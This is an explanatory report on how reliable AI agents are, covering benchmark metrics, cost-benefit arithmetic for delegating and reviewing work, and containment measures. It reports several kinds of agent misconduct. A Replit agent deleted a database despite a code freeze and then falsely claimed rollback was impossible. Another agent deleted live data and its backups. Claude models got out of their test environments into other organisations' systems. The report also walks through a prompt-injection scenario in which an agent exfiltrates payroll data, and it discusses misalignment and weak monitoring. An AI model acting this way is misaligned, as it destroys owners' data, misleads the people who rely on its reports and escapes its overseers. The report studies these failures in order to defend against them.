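Agents released in late 2026 still fail many tasks that they can do. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday work in a simulated organisation, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, solving 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. It solved the other 32 tasks in some runs but not others, and in 16 of these it did something the task prohibited during a failed run, such as making an advertiser an offer nobody had approved. For a company that lets the agent act unsupervised, such a run is worse than an unfinished task.

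A model's rank can depend heavily on which measure the evaluator uses. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once in 20 runs (93.89%), but its pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs (58.31%) and second on pass^20 (46.89%). If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. Most of its successes must therefore have come from tasks it almost always passes, as with the refund agent that fails only on gift cards.

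*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in unfamiliar projects, found a similar trade-off. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra 36, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 every time and Opus 5.5 only nine. Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for a programmer who can check several attempts, but GPT-6 Astra would be better when the first attempt needs to be right.

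Running each task once can't show how reliable an agent is, and averaging repeated runs can hide inconsistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-ran tasks whose results other evaluators had already recorded. Tasks recorded as passes tended to do worse and tasks recorded as failures tended to do better, so the average barely changed. But agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, and only 12 of those every time.

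### The Princeton reliability study

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing changes. Robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a rephrased request or a failing tool. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

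The table gives six of the metrics. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Prompt robustness | Accuracy on rephrased requests divided by accuracy on the originals, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
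| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, over tasks that have any |

The refund agent that always fails on gift cards has an outcome consistency of 1. The agent that fails at random on one run in ten scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.

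An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Its discrimination score is 0.5, the same as chance, because it reports the same confidence for successes and failures. The study's summary measure of predictability takes both calibration and discrimination into account. It is based on the Brier score and equals 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

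The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. Their safety score, 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity), has the same weakness to some extent. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, although it broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and the violations had an average severity of 0.6 out of 1.

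#### What the study tested

The final version reports results for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had verified.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could. They also gave the agents five rephrasings of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

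Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists two corrections to the preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency scored a task 0 unless every run had the same result, so four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers also found and blocked three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA questions, including looking up copies online. The preprint's charts therefore understate agents' consistency, and their results may count some answers that agents had looked up.

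#### How much reliability improved

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability.

Comparing the ranges of accuracy and reliability scores exaggerates how far reliability lags, because weak agents can get high reliability scores. An agent that nearly always fails scores high on consistency, and one that fails as often after a request is rephrased as before scores high on robustness. Accuracy and reliability can also be compared by how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one (20% against 83%), while its shortfall in reliability is about half as large (0.15 against 0.31). By this measure, reliability still improves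 more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is smaller.

The next table uses the tracker's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, and its pages for GPT-5.5 and GAIA.

| Agent and benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
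| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 was more reliable than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, mostly because its confidence was more informative. Greater consistency contributed much less. On GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

The individual metrics also improved unevenly. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On GAIA, models did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

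The study is narrow, with one harness per benchmark and only 26 tasks on τ-bench. It also predates many models in use in late 2026. The newest it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no results for GPT-6, Gemini 4, or Claude Opus 4.8 and later.

Other fields have begun to use its metrics. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends most of them for testing financial agents, but without combining the results into one score. It also recommends that organisations set minimum results before the test, so that they can't lower the standard after seeing how the agent did.

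### Humanity's First Exam

The newest models also fail some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the details but keep the same logic.

Each model answered every prompt six times. The pass^k estimator used these runs to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in total. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

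| | One run of one prompt | Four runs of one prompt | Four runs of all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

For the top five models, repeating the same prompt lowers the score by little more than one percentage point. Most of the drop comes from requiring the model to answer all four variants correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra gives nearly the same results on every run, so its few failures are mostly on prompts it consistently gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts a model always fails and half from prompts it fails only sometimes.

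A consistent failure can still be hard to predict. Among the top 12 models, most prompt families with any failure had only one prompt that caused trouble. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused few problems. A company that tests an agent on one version of a request may therefore miss a failure on another version that a person would consider equivalent.

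More reasoning helped with text and symbols but hardly at all with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the strict measure from 55% to 98% for mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision tasks. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers across all models.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools, but nobody measured how well one person does on all four variants over repeated attempts. The exam tests single answers without tools, so its results apply to agents only indirectly, though an agent that misreads one number in a screenshot can still ruin an otherwise correct run.

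### How many runs a reliability claim needs

A company may want to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)^n. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when q is 0.001:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

This requires 2,995 runs without a single failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs is three divided by the failure rate.

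| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one run fails, the company needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. Even if its true failure rate is one in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs.

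Most benchmarks are far too small to support claims of this kind. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for tasks that agents had passed without legitimately solving them. It found none among 68 tasks for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extended to 5.35%.

Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve the problem, because runs of one task tend to have the same result. Suppose an agent passed all five runs of all 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study. If the 130 runs were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above 2.3%. If each task always gave the same result, there would be only 26 independent observations, which would rule out only rates above 11%. The tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. Testing the agent on three thousand refund requests would not reveal the gift-card problem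 if none involved a gift card.

The shop could easily run its agent on 3,000 old requests, although a clerk who spent a minute checking each draft would need 50 hours. But the payroll agent's employer can't carry out 3,000 three-week payroll moves. It could test parts of the job separately, for example by having the agent enter thousands of tax codes, but this would miss failures that arise only when the parts interact, such as an outdated note that misleads the agent two weeks later. A new model or harness could also change the failure rate, so the employer would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each update.

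### Whether reliability follows capability

Reliability might simply follow capability with a delay, in which case developers could wait for better models. The arithmetic of pass^k alone produces such a delay. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 50% to 70%, pass^8 rises only from 0.4% to 6%. It reaches 43% when the success rate is 90%, and 92% when it is 99%. Consistency can therefore seem to stall for a long time and then improve quickly, even if nobody works on it separately.

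*OpenGameEval* (2026) tests agents on game programming. Success fell by about 31 percentage points when agents had to succeed in all five runs instead of at least one of five. But the models ranked in nearly the same order by single-run success as by success in all five runs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the strict measure, compared with 50% for Fable 5.1.

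Agents may also need better models to cope with difficult conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that contained realistic hazards. The five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, a much larger drop than the mild faults in the Princeton study caused. Every model that was run four times lost more tasks by failing them in every run than by failing them in only some runs, so running the agent again won't recover most of the lost tasks.

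Even so, agents with similar accuracy can differ considerably in reliability, as GPT-6 Astra's high rank on pass^20 shows. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work. Discrimination, the ability to recognise which tasks it has failed, is the best candidate for work separate from work on accuracy. A model can solve more tasks without improving at this, as happened on GAIA, and a company needs it to decide which results a person should check.

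How quickly agents will become more reliable is uncertain. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They therefore don't believe that agents will reach 100% in three years, as they would if the trend continued in a straight line. In their view, agents that work alone on high-stakes tasks need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. Proving 99.999% accuracy with the same 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

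## Actions that are costly or impossible to undo

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how much harm its failures do. A refund agent that sent its own replies could fail once in twenty requests and still save the shop money, but a payroll agent that failed as often probably wouldn't be worth using.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a successful run is worth V and a failed run costs L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain per run is:

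gain = pV − (1 − p)L

Delegating the task pays when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > L / (V + L)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to do more good than harm on average. If a failure does 99 times as much harm, that threshold rises to 99%.

The table applies the formula to three tasks, using invented amounts. V is the value of the working time the agent saves. For the refund, L is the price of a kettle; for the payroll, it is the cost of corrections, penalties and lost time; and for the invoice, it is the whole payment.

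| Task | V | L | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund reply, sent without review | €3 | €30 | 91% |
| Payroll move | €6,000 | €200,000 | 97.1% |
| Paying one large invoice | €5 | €400,000 | 99.999%, or one failure in 80,000 |

The invoice is the shortest of the three tasks but requires by far the highest success rate. Delegation gets harder as tasks get longer, because agents succeed at them less often, and as stakes rise, because the agent needs a higher success rate.

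Rabanser and colleagues consider 99.9% to 99.999% reliability necessary for unattended high-stakes work. By the formula, that range suits tasks where a failure loses roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times what a success is worth. The invoice's ratio falls within those limits, but the payroll move's ratio of 33 does not. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the same team submitted to the US government, recommends learning from IEC 61508. This industrial safety standard sets stricter targets for failure rates when failures have worse consequences.

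The formula calculates an average, which can be misleading when a single loss is very large. At a 98% success rate, the payroll agent gains an average of €1,880 per move, but each move has a one in fifty chance of costing the company €200,000. A company that couldn't survive that loss should not take the risk. Showing that an agent exceeds the 97.1% threshold would take about 100 payroll moves without a failure.

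The formula is too strict, though, if people also fail at the task. Suppose an experienced person would cost €6,000 and get the payroll move badly wrong 2% of the time. The €6,000 saved by using the agent is 3% of the €200,000 loss, so the agent would be cheaper on average as long as it failed less than 5% of the time.

### When a reviewer is worth the cost

Now suppose a reviewer checks each result at a cost of h and catches a share c of the failures. If a failure that the reviewer catches does no harm but also brings no benefit, the average gain becomes:

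gain = pV − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − h

Review adds h to the cost of every run and saves L whenever it catches a failure. It is therefore worthwhile when (1 − p)cL is greater than h, which means the failure rate, 1 − p, is above h/(cL).

Suppose the review for the payroll move takes 20 hours of the manager's time and costs €1,500. The table shows the average gain per move.

| | Agent succeeds 90% of the time | 99% | 99.5% |
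|---|---|---|---|
| No review | −€14,600 | €3,940 | €4,970 |
| Reviewer catches half of the failures | −€6,100 | €3,440 | €3,970 |
| Reviewer catches nine in ten | €1,900 | €4,240 | €4,370 |

Careful review lowers the success rate an agent needs to be worth using from 97.1% to about 83%, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time becomes worth using. That agent is still not worth using if the reviewer misses half of its failures. For an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time, either kind of review costs more than it saves. Careful review stops being worthwhile once the agent fails less than about 0.8% of the time.

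The Princeton submission describes the same difference. Moderate reliability may be enough when a person approves the output before it takes effect, which helps explain why coding assistants spread despite their mistakes. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

In practice, c depends on how closely the reviewer looks, and people tend to look less closely when nearly everything they see is fine. Someone who approves ten actions each workday, with one in a thousand wrong, will see a wrong one about every five months. Review becomes a formality when c falls close to zero while everyone still relies on the reviewer. Claude Code's users, who approved nearly all permission prompts, may have been partway to that point. A company can measure c by occasionally adding a known error to the queue and recording whether the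 reviewer catches it.

It also helps to review fewer actions. Comparing the account number on a €400,000 invoice with the one on file might cost €1 and catch 90% of the errors, so it is worth doing unless the agent fails less than once in 360,000 transfers. Reading a refund reply might cost 50 cents and catch 80% of failures, so it stops being worth the money when the failure rate drops to about 2%.

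### Deleted databases and what could be recovered

Being able to undo a mistake lowers L, the average loss from a failure. Suppose an agent does a routine database job worth €100, and deleting the database by mistake would cost €500,000. The job breaks even if the agent deletes the database about once in 5,000 runs. If a backup has a 99% chance of restoring everything for €5,000, the average loss falls to about €10,000, and the job breaks even at one deletion in 100 runs. In this example, adding the backup helps the company about as much as cutting the agent's mistakes to one fiftieth.

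In July 2025, the programming platform Replit's agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was testing it, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, that it produced fake data, and that it wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible.

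The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that includes database changes. Lemkin tried it despite the agent's advice and recovered the data, according to Vanlightly, a blogger on software systems. The loss was temporary but could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent. An agent's account of the damage it has done needs checking as much as its other work.

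A more serious case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. He said a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it deleted the live database and its backups with a single request. The deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

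The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. The hosting company, Railway, let one request erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data. The agent also had an access token, a kind of digital key, that worked on both the live system and the test copy. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive helped restore data, but PocketOS expected full reconstruction to take weeks.

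Amazon's cloud service restored DataTalks.Club's deleted database within 24 hours. The owner later added backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and settings that block deletion. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that none of these precautions changed the agent.

Other owners have been less lucky. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the lost production work at "hundreds of days". These cases became news because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents destroy data. But they show that the same kind of mistake can set an owner back a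 day or many months, depending on what the owner can restore.

### Delayed harm and shared mistakes

The loss from a mistake can keep growing until someone notices it. If a wrong tax code costs each of twelve employees €80 a month, the total is €960 if someone notices on the first payslip and €11,520 if nobody notices for a year. The mistake may also become harder to repair. If the company keeps each backup for only 30 days, an error discovered on day 40 can no longer be fixed by restoring a copy from before it happened.

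Many copies of one agent can also make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same payroll agent and each has a 1% chance of a failed move. If the failures are independent, about ten employers will have trouble, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If every failure comes from the model misreading one new tax rule, there is a 99% chance that no employer has trouble and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten failures in both cases, but a supplier that can help ten customers at once can't help 1,000. Separate agents in one system can also fail together. According to the Princeton submission, agents may accept another agent's wrong output as a premise, which makes the cause hard to find.

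The organisation that uses the agent usually has to bear these losses. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Princeton submission cites the case as establishing that organisations are responsible for their agents' output.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

The failures described so far have been accidents, but outsiders can also cause them deliberately. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. This can work because the harness adds the text to the same prompt as the user's instructions. The model has to infer from wording and labels which text has authority, and it can get this wrong.

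In the payroll move, the agent writes to employees whose records have gaps. An attacker who has taken over one employee's email account could reply with the missing date of birth and add that the payroll manager wants the full salary list sent to an outside auditor. If the agent treats this as an instruction, it will send the bank details of 600 people to the attacker, and restoring a backup won't undo the disclosure.

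A success rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of how often such attacks succeed, because attackers choose the cases where the agent fails. They can also keep trying. If each planted instruction has an independent 1 in 200 chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 messages has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also look for the most damaging failures, so L is likely to be higher than for accidents. Long tasks give them more opportunities. In Prakash's example, the agent waits three weeks for its goods, and every message the supplier sends in that time adds outside text to the prompt.

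Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but limiting what the agent can do protects the company even when an attempt succeeds. To steal the salary list through planted instructions, the attacker needs an agent that reads outsiders' text, has access to the list and can send it somewhere. The company could have one agent read the replies and pass only the missing fields, in a fixed format, to a second agent that handles the salaries. An attacker could still put a false bank account in one of those fields, so the company would need to check changes of account separately.

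### Limiting what a failed run can do

Lemkin's freeze depended at least partly on the agent following instructions. With permissions, the system that receives the agent's request checks whether it is allowed before acting. If the token allows only reading, the database will not delete anything, whatever the model writes. The payroll agent could have a token that reads the old system, another that writes to the new one, and none that releases payments. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the live database with a token limited to the test copy. However, narrow permissions take work to set up, and an agent that is often blocked by them will need help from someone with wider access.

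Rehearsal means doing the job on a copy first. The agent converts the copied records, and a program or person compares the result with the original. Once the result is right, the harness should run the saved commands on the live system instead of having the model write them again. A rehearsal can't show how the outside world will react, since real employees don't answer emails from a test system. Employees' records may also change between the rehearsal and the real move.

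Delaying the final step of an action leaves time to reverse it. A delete command can hide a record for seven days before erasing it, and a payment file can wait until the next morning. The delay does little harm when the task isn't urgent, but it only helps if somebody looks for errors in the meantime. For example, a company could send all 600 employees their new payslips three days before the money leaves its account. Each employee would have only one payslip to check and a good reason to read it carefully.

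A spending limit caps L directly. The bank or payment system has to enforce it, and it has to cover total spending as well as single payments. Otherwise the agent could pay €400,000 in 400 instalments of €1,000. The limit also has to allow for how long the account might go unchecked, since an agent that can spend €2,000 a day could lose €42,000 in three weeks.

A person's attention is most valuable when approving actions that can't be undone. The harness keeps a list of these actions, and when the model requests one, the harness stores the request and pauses. For a payment, the approver sees the exact recipient and amount, along with evidence from outside the agent, such as the supplier's account number on file. If the person approves, the harness carries out the stored request. Any change to the request requires a new approval. This process doesn't protect against irreversible actions missing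 from the list. Sending an email can be as irreversible as making a payment, and a deleted file is hard to restore without a backup.

These measures don't make the agent more accurate. According to the Princeton submission, rollback and undo are especially important when an agent works unattended, since nobody can catch an error before it takes effect.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is an example of how an organisation can loosen oversight in stages. In October 2026, the state let Nolla Health begin a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period.

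Nolla's system can only choose among preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured answers, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It treats only adults, prescribes no oral medicines, and doesn't handle severe acne. These limits keep L low, because a patient whose cream irritates the skin can usually stop using it. Mistaking a dangerous spot for acne would be a much more serious error, and it might take longer to show.

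| Stage | Physician's review | What it can do about a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Prevent it |
| Next 500 patients | Reviews the prescriptions every day, after the system has issued them | Correct it within about a day |
| Afterwards, until 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample every week | Reveal a pattern of errors |

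The early stages can provide only limited evidence. If the physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, they can rule out a serious error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. After 600 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.5%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two doctors may choose different creams, but a 4% disagreement rate would mean about 20 disputed prescriptions in the second stage.

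Sampling in the third stage is much more likely to catch repeated errors than single ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one in 200 is wrong for the same reason, and physicians review a tenth of them. The sample has a 41% chance of including a wrong prescription in the first week and an 88% chance within four weeks. About 20 patients would have received one by then. If a mistake affects only one patient, there is a 90% chance that no physician reviews it.

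The company also has a financial reason to loosen the review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review would use up the first month's fee. This gives the company an incentive to reach the third stage whether or not the evidence is good enough, which is a reason for an outside body to set the conditions.

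Patient counts define the stages. A stronger design would also set in advance an error rate that stops the pilot or sends it back a stage. Utah used larger numbers in an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and review afterward for the next 1,000, with complex cases going to clinicians.

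The state's permission may not be enough to make the system legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether an AI tool can legally prescribe at all.

### Whether an agent shares its user's aims

An agent could also cause harm because it pursues aims that differ from its user's, a problem called misalignment. This would undermine the calculations above, which assume that an agent's failure rate in tests predicts its failure rate in real use. A misaligned agent might behave well during tests and badly once it has wide permissions and little supervision. Its failures could then occur mostly in the actions with the highest stakes.

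Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses this risk for the company's own models and analyses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

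METR published a review of that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

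METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers were very critical of the evidence even under this arrangement.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities becomes weaker as models improve. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks, so it also relied on general trends and information from Anthropic. If future models can do such projects, the case for low risk will have to rest on safeguards and alignment, the parts the reviewers found least persuasive.

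Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got beyond their intended test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

A payroll manager can't determine whether a model shares the company's aims, but some safeguards work either way. An access token without permission to release payments stops the agent from releasing one, whether the agent misread a document, followed a planted instruction or had an aim of its own. Human approval is more vulnerable because a misaligned agent could describe a harmful action in reassuring terms. The approver should therefore see the payment file itself and records that the agent could not have changed.

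## Telling an advance from a demonstration

A demonstration shows that an agent did something at least once. An advance means that agents can now do a kind of work they couldn't do before, or can do it much more reliably or cheaply. Announcements often leave out the facts that separate the two, and seven questions help to recover them:

1. How many attempts did the maker make, and how many did it show?
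2. What did people do before, during and after the run?
3. Was the task new to the model?
4. Who checked the result, and how?
5. What did it cost, and would a simpler method have done as well?
6. Have outsiders repeated it?
7. Does the agent also succeed at tasks its maker didn't choose?

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued early for asking several of these questions in *AI Agents That Matter*. They asked researchers to report cost alongside accuracy and to hide some test tasks from the people who build the agents. The agents they studied are now obsolete, but their arguments don't depend on which model an agent uses.

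### Attempts made and attempts shown

Suppose an agent succeeds at 5% of tasks of a certain kind. A company that runs it on 50 such tasks has a 92% chance of at least one success, which it can show in a video. The video could look the same if the agent succeeded 95% of the time.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is a useful example because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. That figure alone doesn't show how often the model fails. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. This is a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians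 had left open, but a mathematician with another problem of the same kind should expect about a 90% chance that the model will fail.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day were 0.4% of the collection, although readers can't find every error in a day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them.

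### What people and earlier work contributed

An agent can run for days without a new prompt and still depend heavily on what people did beforehand. Martinho, Constant and colleagues are unusually open about this in *Introducing Kitesurf*. Kitesurf is a web browser for AI agents, which the internet company Cloudflare built in 12 weeks with the help of coding agents. The first attempt, in which an agent tried to adapt an existing program, went badly until people gave the agent a solid plan and a clear definition of success. After that, people decided which features the agents should work on and in what order, designed the overall structure and reviewed the agents' approaches. Kitesurf now passes more than 215,000 public tests of web standards, and anyone can try it. It is good evidence of what a skilled team can do with agents, but much weaker evidence of what the agents could do without the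 team.

The model may also have seen the answer before. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* recounts an earlier claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, found that GPT-5 had turned up solutions already in the published literature. Finding a forgotten solution can save a mathematician a lot of time, but it is a different ability from proving something new. When OpenAI later announced its own proof, it published remarks by nine mathematicians who had checked the proof.

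### Checks, costs and tests by outsiders

Developers who score their own agents can unintentionally make mistakes in their own favour. Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers of two agents, LATS and STeP, had marked some wrongly completed tasks as correct. Many published scores were also higher than the best result Kapoor and colleagues got in five runs trying to reproduce them.

Cost matters even to people who won't pay for the agent, because an agent can get a higher score simply by trying more often. Kapoor and colleagues tested three published agents with elaborate debugging and reflection methods against some simple agents on 164 short programming problems. One simple agent retried up to five times when its code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best published agent. LATS, one of the three published agents, cost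 more than 50 times as much as this simple agent. The elaborate methods may still help on harder problems, but this comparison provides no evidence that they do.

Reporting has improved since then, though unevenly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the cost of individual runs, and that testing one agent on a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives less detail about costs.

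An agent may also succeed only at the tasks its developers prepared for. STeP once led the ranking on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites, with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for those tasks. To find a user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. This made sense for the developers' own research, but the score was of little use to someone who wanted an agent for other websites. Of eight benchmarks meant to cover a whole field, such as web browsing, Kapoor and colleagues found only one whose makers had held back suitable tasks or planned to.

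### Four demonstrations

Four well-known demonstrations differ greatly in how much they let outsiders check.

| | Devin | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2024 | January 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
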